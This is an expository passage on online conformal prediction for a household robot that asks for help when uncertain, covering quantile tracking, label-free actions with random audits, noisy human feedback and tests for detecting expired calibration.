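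In the example of the two bowls, the robot missed because the metal bowl's score of 0.70 was just above the threshold of 0.68. With a step of 0.05, this miss raises the threshold to 0.7225. The set would now include both bowls, and the robot would ask for help. But each hit lowers the threshold by 0.0075, so after four hits it falls to 0.6925 and the robot would make the same mistake.

In a test on Amazon's stock price, both methods had coverage close to the target when the steps were large. Adaptive conformal inference achieved this by frequently returning infinite sets, while quantile tracking made much smaller corrections. The difference matters less for a robot that asks for help, because an infinite threshold only makes it ask a question, but a robot that has to move around people can't find a path if the safety distance is infinite.

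Quantile tracking also needs no calibration set after the start, and the robot only has to find out whether it missed. This helps in tasks with several steps, because nobody observes the correct path's scores after the first miss.

### What a long-run average leaves open

Without assumptions about the future, a method can guarantee coverage on a particular task only by including every option. Online methods therefore guarantee average coverage over the whole stream of tasks, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as weaker than the usual guarantee.

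A useless rule can meet the long-run coverage target. For example, a robot could offer every option on 85% of its tasks and none on the other 15%, without looking at the task. Its long-run coverage would be exactly 0.85, but it would never act on its own. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out this loophole in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* and close it with a second measure, regret. If the correct action has score s and the threshold is q, the loss is (1 − ε)(s − q) when the threshold is too low and ε(q − s) when it is too high. Regret is the robot's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed threshold. The useless rule's regret can grow in proportion to the number of tasks, while a sensible update keeps regret growing more slowly.

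Adaptive conformal inference may also achieve its good average partly through errors that cancel out, if the working rate swings between too high and too low. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, credit this criticism to Bastani and colleagues. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that quantile tracking with a fixed step leads to thresholds with coverage of exactly 0 infinitely often, and of exactly 1 infinitely often, even if the tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The owner of a household robot will see ordinary fluctuations of a few percentage points, but probably never these extremes. With a step of 0.01, it would take more than 450 hits in a row to lower the threshold from 0.68 to zero.

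Misses can also cluster. Suppose the robot misses on 12% of its first 2,000 tasks, then the family moves house and it misses on 75 of the next 100. The miss rate over all 2,100 tasks is exactly 15%, even though the robot missed on three quarters of its tasks for ten days.

The update makes the worst clusters impossible if the step is large enough, because the cancellation in the proof works for any stretch of tasks. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, state this as a bound. For scores between 0 and 1, the miss rate in any window of W tasks is at most

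ε + (1 + η)/(ηW).

With a step of 0.05, this bound on the miss rate is 0.36 over 100 tasks, so the 75 misses could not have happened. The bound is 0.45 over a week and 0.22 over a month of 300 tasks. With a step of 0.01, it guarantees nothing over a week and is 0.49 over a month.

The average can also hide failures on one kind of task, such as the handmade mugs, where the correct action has a score of 0.94. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani suggest adding up the errors separately for each group of similar inputs. A separate threshold for mugs, starting at 0.68 with a step of 0.05, would pass 0.94 after seven misses, which would take two weeks at one mug request every two days.

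### When the set is empty

An empty prediction set counts as a miss in forecasting, but a robot that produces one can still complete the task because it hasn't acted yet. It should ask for help and show the person its full menu of actions, since an empty list would leave nothing to choose from. If the right action is on the menu, the task succeeds.

The update should still count an empty set as a miss, even when the person's help saves the task. If the robot counted it as a hit, the threshold would fall further and more sets would be empty, and this could continue until the robot asked about every task. Counting empty sets as misses keeps the proof valid. The share of failed tasks is then lower than the recorded miss rate, because the person saves some of the tasks recorded as misses.

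The robot could instead carry out its highest-rated option whenever the set is empty. This is reasonable if the robot has been doing well and the threshold has therefore fallen so low that even an option with a probability of 0.93 is excluded. It is a bad idea in an unfamiliar room, where the model may not rate any option clearly above the others, so asking for help is the safer default.

Keeping the threshold at or above 0.5 avoids most of these cases. At 0.5, an option needs a probability of at least 0.5 to enter the set, so two options can enter together only if each has exactly 0.5. Lowering the threshold further raises the required probability, which removes almost no ambiguity and mainly turns sets with one member into empty sets. The robot then asks more questions and records more misses.

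The floor also limits clusters of misses. It removes the guarantee's lower limit on misses, which no owner needs, and tightens the upper limit, because the threshold has less room to rise. With a step of 0.05, the threshold can't exceed 1.0425, so it can rise by at most 0.5425 within any stretch of tasks. Misses can therefore exceed 15% of the tasks in that stretch by at most 0.5425/0.05, or 10.85. In any month of 300 tasks, the robot has at most 55 misses (18%), compared with 66 (22%) without the floor. In any week of 70 tasks, it has at most 21 misses instead of 31.

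### Persistent errors and predictable changes

Quantile tracking responds to one outcome at a time. If its step is too small, coverage can stay off target for a long time. Conformal PID control, from the same paper by Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, uses the three parts of a standard industrial controller. Its proportional part is quantile tracking.

The integral part adds a correction based on the total number of excess misses. The correction is small at first, then grows steeply until the set contains everything. This guarantees the long-run average even for unbounded scores. In a test on Google's stock price with a deliberately tiny step, it kept coverage stable for most of the series, but oscillations began towards the end.

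The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that the total goes back to the first day. Their formula also allows a larger total as time passes. With one plausible setting (a saturation constant of 0.1), the correction becomes infinite after 23 excess misses at task 1,000, but only after 70 at the end of a year. A robot that has been running for a long time could therefore perform badly for much longer before this part of the controller applied its full correction. The researchers suggest counting only the errors in a recent window, which would suit a robot that works for months.

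The third part of conformal PID control, called a scorecaster, is a second model that predicts the next threshold from past data. It could learn that Saturday's requests are harder than Monday's and raise the threshold before the first miss of the weekend. In a test on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California with a coverage target of 80%, the official forecast's intervals missed 8 times in 10 weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21. Conformal PID control missed 3 times because its scorecaster had learned from errors in other states. If the scores have no predictable pattern, a scorecaster only adds noise and can make coverage less stable.

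All three parts have settings that the user must choose. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several controllers with different settings, because the settings that work well during a sudden change differ from those that work well in quiet periods.

### Quiet periods and sudden changes

Even if nothing changes for months, a fixed step keeps the threshold fluctuating. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates let the step shrink over time, for example as 1/t^0.6. A miss then raises the threshold by 0.013 at task 1,000 and by 0.006 after a year. If the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, the threshold converges to the correct value, so coverage approaches the target on each task as well as on average. The long-run guarantee still holds for arbitrary sequences, but average coverage approaches the target more slowly.

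They compared the shrinking step with a fixed step of 0.05 on Australian electricity data, which shift over time, and on shuffled images, which do not. All versions had almost the same long-run coverage. Over rolling windows of 1,000 cases, the fixed step's average coverage stayed closer to the target. But when they used separate data to estimate coverage at each moment, coverage swung widely with the fixed step and stayed much closer to the target with the shrinking step. The fixed step had kept its rolling average steady by overcorrecting after every chance run of misses. An owner who compared monthly averages would therefore choose the fixed step, even though its coverage at any given moment is less reliable.

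A shrinking step makes the robot slow to react to change. The owner can reset the step to a larger value when they suspect a shift, but each reset weakens the guarantee. If the step falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and stays there, the bound on the average error after 1,000 tasks is 0.105. If the owner resets the step to 0.05 once and lets it fall again, the bound rises to 0.273. After a year, the bound with the reset falls to 0.075.

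Gibbs and Candès's 2022 method chooses the step automatically. It runs several copies of adaptive conformal inference in parallel, each with a different step, and favours those that have recently performed well. An earlier method gave old and recent results similar weight, so it was slow to switch to a larger step after a long stable period.

Bhatnagar and colleagues go further and start a new copy with every task. Half of the copies live for only a short time, a quarter for twice as long, an eighth for four times as long, and so on. After a sudden change, the youngest copies have seen only the new conditions, and the method soon gives them more weight. The researchers prove a bound on regret that holds over every interval at once. For the household robot, this bound doesn't drop below the largest possible loss until the interval reaches about 2,800 tasks, or nine months, so the experiments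 are better evidence than the proof.

These experiments used 5,111 time series with a target coverage of 90%. The table shows the results for 4,227 daily series, using the least accurate of three forecasting models. The last column shows the largest gap between actual and target coverage over any 20 consecutive forecasts, averaged over the series.

| Method | Overall coverage | Largest gap over 20 forecasts |
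|---|---|---|
| Quantile of all past scores | 60% | 61 points |
| Recency weights | 72% | 56 points |
| Several step sizes, adjusting the working rate | 77% | 40 points |
| Several step sizes, adjusting the threshold | 87% | 21 points |
| New copies all the time (strongly adaptive) | 87% | 17 points |

Switching from adjusting the working rate to adjusting the threshold made a bigger difference than using the more elaborate scheme with new copies. With the most accurate forecaster, the gap ranged only from 24 to 30 points across methods, so the choice of method matters most when the underlying model is poor. Even the best method had bad stretches of 20 forecasts, which would be two days for the household robot.

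Both of these methods require knowing how each copy would have done with its own threshold. To work this out, the robot must look up the score of the right action, so somebody must tell it which action was right, not just that it missed.

### Evidence from moving robots

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues applied adaptive conformal inference to motion planning in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2023). The robot forecasts where people or vehicles will go, checks the forecasts against what they actually do, and adjusts its safety distance. Outcomes are easy to observe in this setting because the robot sees a pedestrian's true position moments after predicting it.

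*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with two controllers that adjust the safety distance directly. A simulated robot had to cross a 10 by 10 metre area where eight pedestrians walked in random directions. The pedestrians' movements differed from those the forecasting model had learned, so its errors were larger than expected.

| Calibration method | Reached the goal in time | Collided | Travel time |
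|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s |
| Quantile tracking | 100% | 20% | 29.5 s |
| Quantile tracking with an integral part | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s |

Adaptive conformal inference repeatedly diverged to an infinite safety distance. The planner then found no permissible path, and the robot made long detours or ran out of time. The robot collided less often with this method than with the others, but the gap may be a single run, which could be chance. The paper's main comparison used ten runs per setting. If this test did too, the success rates amount to two successful runs against ten, a difference too large to put down to chance.

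The planner contributed to the failure. When Guo and colleagues made their own planner treat the safety distances as nearly absolute limits, travel time rose from 28.8 to 46.8 seconds. CoCoNav therefore treats them as strong preferences while searching for a path, then checks the path against the full distances before moving. If the path fails, the robot tries slowing down, turning or braking. The guarantee limits how often the robot comes too close to someone, but the limit includes extra terms for moments when the robot lost track of a pedestrian or found no path that passed the check.

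A help-seeking robot wouldn't get stuck in this way, since it can always ask. But it can handle delayed outcomes as CoCoNav does. CoCoNav's robot learns only later whether a forecast 12 steps ahead was right, so it stores the safety distance it used at the time and compares the forecast's error with that distance. A family may not notice until the evening that the mugs went into the dishwasher, so a household robot should likewise store each prediction set until it learns the outcome.

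In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prevent divergence by multiplying the safety distance by a factor kept between two limits. With these limits, the assumption-free proof no longer applies. Their guarantee instead requires that the upper limit is large enough to bring the miss rate below the target, and that a larger factor always means fewer misses. They tested the method only in a few simulations.

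Huang and colleagues used the threshold to decide when a simulated car should switch from a fast driving policy to a cautious one. A model predicted how close other cars would come, and the car switched when that prediction plus the threshold from quantile tracking indicated danger. The researchers trained everything at 20 to 30 metres per second and then allowed higher speeds. The table shows how many seconds the car drove before a collision, out of a maximum of 40.

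| Driving policy | Up to 30 m/s | Up to 40 m/s | Up to 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy only | 33.6 | 19.4 | 13.3 |
| Policy trained with the threshold as an input | 32.2 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Switching between fast and cautious | 38.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 |

The switching car was also slower, averaging about 24 to 25 metres per second, compared with 29 to 36 for the fast policy. But at equal collision rates, it drove faster than a version that decided when to switch using the prediction alone. The policy trained with the threshold as an input did worse, possibly because its training included only low thresholds. In a second test, a four-legged robot slowed down when it predicted that its camera would lose track of its position. It followed most routes more accurately than without the threshold, but the researchers repeated each route only three times.

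The guarantee for such policies assumes only that the robot has some behaviour that will bring its miss rate below the target if continued for long enough. For the car, this was cautious driving. A household robot can meet the assumption by asking about everything, as long as people answer correctly.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) reports the test closest to a household robot's work. A robot arm that could ask an expert for help had learned to wipe a line off a surface with a straight motion, and then the expert switched to a zigzag. This is a changed preference, like the family's new rule for its mugs. As the expert's corrections came in, quantile tracking widened the intervals around the robot's planned movements. The robot asked for help more often than one that relied on disagreement between several models, and it learned the new movement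 faster. Zhao and colleagues caution that the coverage guarantee applies over the long run, whereas real deployments are finite.

In all of these tests, the robot got its feedback from its own sensors or from an expert who was watching. A household robot that loads the dishwasher without asking may get no feedback.

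## Get labels for actions the robot took without asking

The household robot learns the right answer mainly when it asks, because the person's reply shows whether the prediction set contained that answer. When the robot acts alone, it usually gets no feedback, so confident mistakes can go unrecorded. An online method that updates only on tasks with a reply therefore uses a sample that makes its performance look better than it is.

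### A threshold that learns only from questions

Suppose the robot's work consists of three kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Share | Model's probabilities | Right action | Prediction set at a threshold of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, model right | 45% | 0.95 for one option | That option | One member, right |
| Clear, model wrong (the handmade mugs) | 15% | 0.90 dishwasher, 0.06 by hand | By hand | One member, wrong |
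| Ambiguous (two bowls) | 40% | 0.55 and 0.40 | Either, equally often | Both, so the robot asks |

Coverage is 85%, which is on target, but all the misses are on tasks where the robot doesn't ask. Every set it asks about is therefore a hit, and quantile tracking with a step of 0.05 lowers the threshold by 0.0075 after each one. After 11 questions, or about three days, the threshold has fallen from 0.68 to 0.5975. The second bowl scores 0.60, so it drops out of the set. The robot now takes the first bowl without asking and is wrong half the time.

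Coverage has fallen to 65% and stays there because the robot no longer asks about anything, so it gets no more replies and the threshold stops changing. It has recorded 11 hits and no misses.

With an outcome for every task, the threshold would have stayed around 0.68, because the 1.5 misses a day would have raised it by 0.064 in total and the 8.5 hits would have lowered it by the same amount.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, observed a similar failure on real tasks. They ran adaptive conformal inference on image classification, document retrieval and auction prices with a target coverage of 90%, and recorded a score only when the prediction set contained the right answer. Coverage fell short of the target in all three cases.

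### Dividing by the probability of a label

Zhao and colleagues, whose robot arm had to follow an expert from a straight wiping motion to a zigzag, correct for missing labels with a method called intermittent quantile tracking. Write p_t for the probability that the robot gets a label on task t, and obs_t for whether it does (1) or does not (0). The update is

q_{t+1} = q_t + (η/p_t) × (err_t − ε) × obs_t.

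If the robot gets a label for one task in ten, each label moves the threshold ten times as far as usual, so on average the threshold moves as it would with a label for every task.

The probability of getting a label can vary from task to task, depending on the request, the prediction set and everything that happened before. But given all this, it must not depend on whether the set was a miss. Complaints from the family don't meet this condition, because people report mistakes more readily than successes.

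The probability of getting a label must also be above zero at every step. A robot that asks only when it is unsure gets a label with probability 1 when its prediction set has several members and 0 when it has one. No weight can make up for labels that never arrive, so this rule must change for the method to work.

For scores between 0 and 1, a constant step η and a label probability of at least p, the bound is

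|average miss rate − ε| ≤ (1 + η/p)/(ηT).

With a step of 0.05 and a label probability of at least 0.1, this is 0.03 after 1,000 tasks, compared with 0.021 when every task gets a label.

Zhao and colleagues' bound limits only the expected miss rate, because their proof averages over which labels arrive, but they state it as if it held in every run. Suppose the robot acts alone on its first 40 tasks, gets a label with probability 0.1 each time, and every correct action scores above the starting threshold. The bound on the miss rate would then be 0.90. But there is a 1.5% chance that no label arrives during those tasks, in which case the threshold doesn't move and the miss rate is 1.

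A guarantee for every run seems to require an outcome on every task, though the outcome can be very crude. In *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026), the program learns only whether the set it chose was a success, and its success rate still approaches the target on any sequence. The paper also warns against capping the control variable, because a cap discards failures that later successes should have made up for. The program should choose everything while the variable is too high and let it come down by itself. (The floor of 0.5 from the last section discards only hits, so it does no harm.)

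Zhao and colleagues tested their update with and without the division by p_t on Amazon's stock price, using labels for only 10% of the days and a coverage target of 90%. The division raised coverage when the steps were small, but with the largest step it made the intervals much wider and left coverage about the same. Every day in this test has the same label probability, so leaving out the division is equivalent to using a smaller step. In the household example, the probabilities are 1 and 0.1, so leaving it out would give the robot's questions ten times the weight of everything else.

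### Tests with an expert who changes the task

ConformalDAgger applies this update to robots that learn by imitation. The robot's policy predicts the expert's next movement, and the threshold sets an interval around the prediction. If the interval grows beyond a limit, the robot asks the expert to take over. After each round, the researchers add the expert's corrections to the training data and retrain the policy, which is called DAgger (dataset aggregation).

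In simulation, a robot carried a cup to the place the expert preferred. The expert also stepped in at random on 20% of the steps, so every step had some chance of being labeled. Partway through 15 rounds, the expert chose a different place, and the share of steps with expert input rose immediately from about 20% to about 60%. With EnsembleDAgger, which asks when several copies of the policy disagree, the share stayed near 30%.

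The intervals missed up to 40% of the expert's movements just after the change, and about 20% later. EnsembleDAgger's figures were 100% and 40%. This is plausible because all its copies learned from the same old demonstrations, so they could all make similar wrong predictions. A third method, LazyDAgger, also detected the change but needed more of the expert's time.

ConformalDAgger had no clear advantage when the expert's preference stayed the same or when only the robot's starting position changed. Its benefit is detecting when the right answer changes. The limit on the interval also needs tuning. With a low limit, the robot asked on 70% to 80% of steps before anything had changed, and with a very high limit it hardly asked and had to rely on the random interventions.

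On the real arm, the robot always asked for help above the limit and never below it. On its own, this rule would have broken the condition on label probabilities, and a robot confident in the straight motion might never have detected the expert's switch to a zigzag. But the interface also requested corrections at random 20% of the time. After the expert switched, the robot itself requested up to about 35 timesteps of help. Once retrained, it produced a more distinct zigzag than the robots trained with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger, which had asked for less help.

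Zhao and colleagues' caveat about finite deployments applies to their own tests. Each simulated round lasted at most 200 steps, and the threshold reset at the start of each round. With a step size of 0.05 and labels on 20% of steps, the bound after 200 steps would be 0.125, almost as large as the household robot's target failure rate.

### When only a hit reveals the right answer

When a person picks from a robot's list, the robot learns the right answer only if the list contains it. Otherwise the person stops the robot, which learns that the list lacked the right answer but not what it should have done. The online learning term for this is semi-bandit feedback.

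Ge and colleagues solve this problem for tasks that are independent draws from one distribution. Their method starts with sets that contain everything, then lowers the threshold as evidence accumulates and never raises it. It adds a safety margin for chance and, after a miss, records the current threshold in place of the unknown score. This works because the method depends only on how many scores are above the right threshold, not on how far above it they are. Over T tasks, the probability that the threshold is never too low is at least 1 − 2/T.

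The method's guarantee also held in the experiments, which lasted 10,000 steps each, but the method is slow for a household. With a horizon of 1,000 tasks, the safety margin stays above 0.15 for the first 307 tasks, so the robot would ask about everything for a month. After 100 days, its target coverage would still be 0.93. A threshold that can only fall also doesn't suit a home that changes, because it can't rise in response to new and harder tasks.

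*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Its algorithm chooses at random from a list of candidate thresholds, favouring those that have done well. If the prediction set contains the right answer, the algorithm receives that answer and can work out how every candidate would have done. If the set misses it, the algorithm can infer only that all lower thresholds would have missed it too. The guarantee holds with high probability for any sequence of tasks, including one in which people react to what the robot did before.

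They tested the new algorithm on image classification with the household robot's target miss rate of 0.15, while the scoring function changed over time. Its miss rate approached the target, whereas the 2024 method's drifted steadily downwards. In a second test, a prediction task whose inputs changed after a third of the run, the new algorithm remained conservative, producing larger sets than necessary.

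Both tests ran for 50,000 steps, which would take the household robot almost 14 years. Even after that many steps, the proven limit on excess misses is more than 30 percentage points with the first test's 200 candidates. Yang and colleagues suspect that a sharper analysis could lower this limit. For now, we can learn more about the method from the experiments than from the proof.

Neither method solves the household robot's problem, because both need a reply on every task, even when the set has only one member. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies the reverse case, where a language model either answers or abstains, and users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only to its answers. The method limits the share of those answers that are wrong.

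A family could give this feedback by rating everything the robot does without asking. They might even prefer this kind of limit to a coverage target, because in the example with three kinds of task, coverage is 85% but a quarter of the actions the robot takes without asking are wrong.

### Either predict or ask

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest. In its setting, the program either produces a prediction set or asks for the right answer, and it gets no feedback on whether the sets it used contained the right answer.

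The algorithm uses a short list of candidate thresholds, for example 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The set contains every option whose probability is within the threshold of the highest one, so a threshold of 0 keeps only the most likely option and a threshold of 1 keeps them all. On each task, the algorithm asks with a fixed probability. Otherwise it picks a threshold at random, strongly favouring those with the highest estimated total reward.

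The reward for a threshold m is 1 − m(1 − β) if the set contains the right answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The setting β works roughly like a coverage target. With β = 0.85, a set that contains the right answer at a threshold of 0.4 earns 0.94, and a set that contains every option earns 0.85. The algorithm therefore favors small sets, as long as they don't miss the right answer too often.

The program never observes these rewards for the sets it uses, so it estimates them from its questions. Each task without a question adds 1 to every candidate's total. A task with a question adds 1 − (1 − reward)/(probability of asking). Suppose the program asks on one task in ten and a candidate would earn 0.94 on every task. The task with the question adds 1 − 0.06/0.1 = 0.4 and the other nine add 9, so the total is 9.4, the same as the candidate would have earned. Dividing by the probability of asking makes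 each answer also count for the tasks without one, as in intermittent quantile tracking.

The algorithm asks on a share T^(−1/3) of the tasks, which is 10% for a horizon of 1,000 tasks and 5% for 8,000. With M candidate thresholds, the guarantee is

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3).

For six candidates and β = 0.85, this gives only 0.48 after 1,000 tasks and 0.67 after 8,000. No β below 1 guarantees 0.85 until the horizon reaches about 14,700 tasks, or four years.

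Part of the shortfall comes from counting every question as a miss. This makes sense for a program that has to produce a set, but a robot that asks for help can use the person's answer to complete the task. Counting questions as successes removes the "+ 1" from the formula and raises the guarantee after 1,000 tasks from 0.48 to 0.58.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot's behaviour doesn't affect which tasks come next. This assumption fails if an owner gives the robot harder jobs as he comes to trust it, though Yang and colleagues' assumption still holds.

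Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithm under distribution shift by training image classifiers on one dataset and running them on another, such as a distorted version of the same images. Coverage was always above both the theoretical bound and the classifier's accuracy. In a harder test, 20,000 distorted images followed 10,000 ordinary ones. Coverage dropped at the change but soon recovered, and it never fell below the bound. However, the bound was only about 0.48 with the settings used, so this is better evidence of recovery than of reliable coverage.

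### A random audit rule for the household robot

The household robot has more information than Skalse and colleagues assume, because it also gets an answer whenever its prediction set has several members. It lacks labels only when the set has one member. Random audits can supply those labels, and intermittent quantile tracking can combine them with the answers to the robot's ordinary questions.

1. If the set doesn't have exactly one member, the robot asks as usual. The label probability is 1.
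2. If the set has one member, the robot draws a random number and asks anyway with probability 10%. It shows the whole menu, because a question such as "Shall I put the mugs in the dishwasher?" may invite a quick yes.
3. After an ordinary question, the threshold moves by η(err − ε). After an audit, it moves by ten times as much. After an action without an audit, it stays where it is.

In the example with three kinds of task, this rule keeps the threshold in balance. Each day, four hits on ambiguous tasks lower the threshold by 4 × 0.15η = 0.6η. On average, the robot audits 0.6 of its six unasked actions a day, and a quarter of these actions are wrong, so the audits raise the threshold by 0.6 × 10 × (0.25 − 0.15)η = 0.6η. If the threshold falls below 0.60 by chance, the robot stops asking about the bowls and makes mistakes on 35% of tasks. The audits continue, and they raise the threshold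 by an average of 2η a day until the robot asks about the bowls again.

The step has to be smaller than before, so the table uses 0.01. At 0.05, a single audited miss would raise the threshold by 0.425, from 0.68 to 1.105. The robot would then ask about every task for a day and a half, and the threshold would take almost six days to return to 0.68. Each audit also stands for unaudited actions, so the recorded miss rate differs from the real one by chance. The table's last column shows the typical size of that difference.

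| Audit probability | Audits per week | Rise in the threshold after an audited miss | Chance gap over 1,000 tasks (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 0.17 | 4.7 points |
| 10% | 4 | 0.085 | 3.3 points |
| 20% | 8 | 0.043 | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 21 | 0.017 | 1.1 points |

An audit probability of 10% seems a reasonable start. It raises the help rate from 40% to 46%. Audits also prevent the mistakes they find, so the share of failed tasks drops from 15% to 13.5%. The update must still count these mistakes as misses, for the same reason it counts an empty set as one. A lower audit probability would spare the family a few questions a week, but the robot would take longer to detect a change in the home.

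Audits find rare mistakes slowly. If the family asks for clean mugs every other day, an audit catches the dishwasher mistake after 20 days on average, when the mugs have already been through about nine washes. The update then raises the threshold only to 0.765, still below the score of 0.94 for washing by hand, so the robot would make the same mistake again. The answer is more useful than the update because the owner can add the new preference to the prompt, although this changes the scores and may call for recalibration.

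The robot can't ask before acting if nobody is at home. If it skips audits at those times, tasks done in an empty house have zero probability of being labeled, and the guarantee no longer covers them. It can instead ask in the evening whether the action was right. This works only if the evidence is still there, as with mugs in the dishwasher, and a late audit can't prevent the mistake.

Some audits will go unanswered. If the family ignores one in five at random, the real label probability is 8% instead of 10%, and the update gives the unasked actions too little weight. In the example, the miss rate would settle at about 16.5% instead of 15%. The owner can correct this by dividing by 0.08 instead of 0.10. But if people tend to ignore audits when they are busy, and the robot makes more mistakes at those times, no single divisor will correct the error.

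The audit probability can vary by task. The robot could audit 20% of requests that involve unfamiliar objects and 5% of routine ones, as long as it records the probability it used. Skalse and colleagues prove for their own algorithm that choosing when to ask in this way can't improve the worst-case guarantee. It can still help if the owner has a good idea of where the mistakes are.

### Helpers who make mistakes

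Wrong answers in an audit can bias coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) analyses what happens when some of the reported hits and misses are false. A false miss raises the threshold and a false hit lowers it. If the two are equally common, their main effects cancel. Otherwise coverage is off by an amount that depends on the difference, and collecting more data doesn't correct it.

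Random errors don't cancel, because there are more hits than misses to misreport. Suppose the person misreports with probability c, whether the robot hit or missed. If the real miss rate is m, the reported rate is (1 − c)m + c(1 − m), and the threshold settles where this equals 0.15. The result is different if the person's only error is sometimes approving a wrong action.

| The person helping | Real miss rate once the threshold has settled |
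|---|---|
| Always right | 15% |
| Wrong at random 5% of the time | 11% |
| Wrong at random 10% of the time | 6% |
| Wrong at random 15% of the time | 0% |
| Approves one wrong action in five | 19% |
| Approves half of all wrong actions | 30% |

Random errors therefore make the robot too cautious. In an image classification test with a 90% coverage target, Wang and colleagues found that coverage rose further above the target and the sets grew as the error rate increased. At an error rate of 15%, false misses alone account for all the misses the household robot's target allows, so it ends up asking about everything.

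A helper who approves wrong actions is more dangerous, because the robot becomes overconfident while its record still looks good. The same thing happens if the robot relies on complaints and treats silence as success. If a family reports only half of the mistakes, the result is the same as in the last row of the table.

Wrong answers also cause failures directly. If the person picks the wrong option on 5% of the robot's questions, and the robot asks on 40% of tasks, up to 2% of all tasks fail even though the set contained the right action. Coverage doesn't count these failures.

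Wang and colleagues propose two repairs. The first ignores reports that can't be true. If the threshold is so high that the set contains everything, a reported miss must be wrong, and if the set is empty, a reported hit must be wrong. This stops the threshold from drifting away but doesn't correct wrong reports when the threshold is in its normal range. The second repair estimates how often reports are wrong. On some tasks, the program deliberately uses a full or empty set, so it knows the true outcome in advance and can spot wrong reports. It then corrects its updates for the estimated error rate. In the image classification test, both repairs brought coverage close to the target with much smaller sets.

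A household robot can occasionally ask about a task whose right answer the owner has written down beforehand, which is more sensible than showing people empty menus. It should count wrongly approved actions separately from wrongly rejected ones, because they move the threshold in opposite directions. The test questions should also resemble real mistakes, because someone who would notice a bowl in the washing machine may still approve the wrong bowl in the microwave.

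People may also answer less carefully when a robot asks more often. The studies of missing and false labels described here don't show whether this happens, because the expert in Zhao and colleagues' simulations always gave the best answer, and Wang and colleagues generated the false reports themselves. If tired helpers make random errors, false misses could raise the threshold, which would make the robot ask more questions and tire the helpers further. If tired helpers approve everything, the robot will ask less but make more mistakes.

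An owner could find out by comparing answers to the test questions from busy and quiet weeks. With one test question a week, he would need a year to measure an error rate of 10% to within about four percentage points. Until he knows more, he should be careful about adding audits. Raising the audit probability from 10% to 20% reduces the chance gap from 3.3 to 2.2 points. But if the extra questions led a previously reliable helper to approve one wrong action in five, the real miss rate would rise from 15% to 19%.

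## Detect that the calibration has expired

After some months, an owner may want to know whether the robot's tasks still resemble the calibration tasks, and whether the robot now misses on more than 15% of them. A change in the tasks may or may not raise the miss rate. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) applied an income model trained on Californian census data to two places whose inputs differed from California's by similar amounts. The model's error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in Washington, D.C., and 27.8% in South Dakota.

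Changes in the robot's inputs and outputs can show that its tasks have changed, but detecting a rise in the miss rate generally requires labels. When the family decided to have its mugs washed by hand, the robot's inputs and outputs stayed the same, so a test without labels is as likely to raise an alarm with the new rule as without it. If the test has a 1% false-alarm rate, it detects the problem only 1% of the time.

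### Compare a batch of new scores with the old ones

The motion planner of Liang and colleagues, which keeps its safety factor between two limits, begins by testing whether its old calibration data still apply. It collects a warm-up batch of new scores and measures their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the calibration scores. Then it joins the two lists, cuts them into blocks of consecutive scores, shuffles the blocks, splits the list again and measures the distance again. After N shuffles,

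p-value = (1 + number of shuffles with at least the real distance)/(N + 1).

The test shuffles whole blocks of scores to keep neighbouring scores together, because they may depend on each other. If the p-value is below a chosen level, the planner discards the calibration data and switches to an online method.

For the household robot, the test needs labels because each score is computed for the correct action. With 70 new scores from one fully labelled week, the p-value drops below 5% only if the distance is at least about 0.18 (ignoring the blocks). With 400 new scores, which take 40 days to collect, about 0.10 is enough. The growth in laundry in the earlier example moved the score distribution by at most 0.12, so the test would usually miss it after a week but could detect it after 40 days.

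The owner can't simply repeat this test every week, because over a year, 52 independent tests at the 5% level have a 93% chance of giving at least one false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) demonstrates the problem in simulations and shows that the usual corrections for repeated testing make real changes much harder to detect.

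### Tests that allow checking at any time

Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by treating the evidence as a gambler's wealth. Each new score gets a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the tasks are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so nobody can make money on average by betting on them. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each task by

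1 + e(p − 0.5),

where e is −1 for a bet on unusually high scores, 1 for a bet on unusually low ones and 0 for no bet. He must choose e before he sees p. A mug task with a p-value of 0.03 multiplies his wealth by 1.47 if he bet on high scores.

If the tasks are exchangeable, the wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 would have an expected wealth above the 1 he started with, which is impossible with fair bets. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the whole deployment, so the owner can check the wealth after every task.

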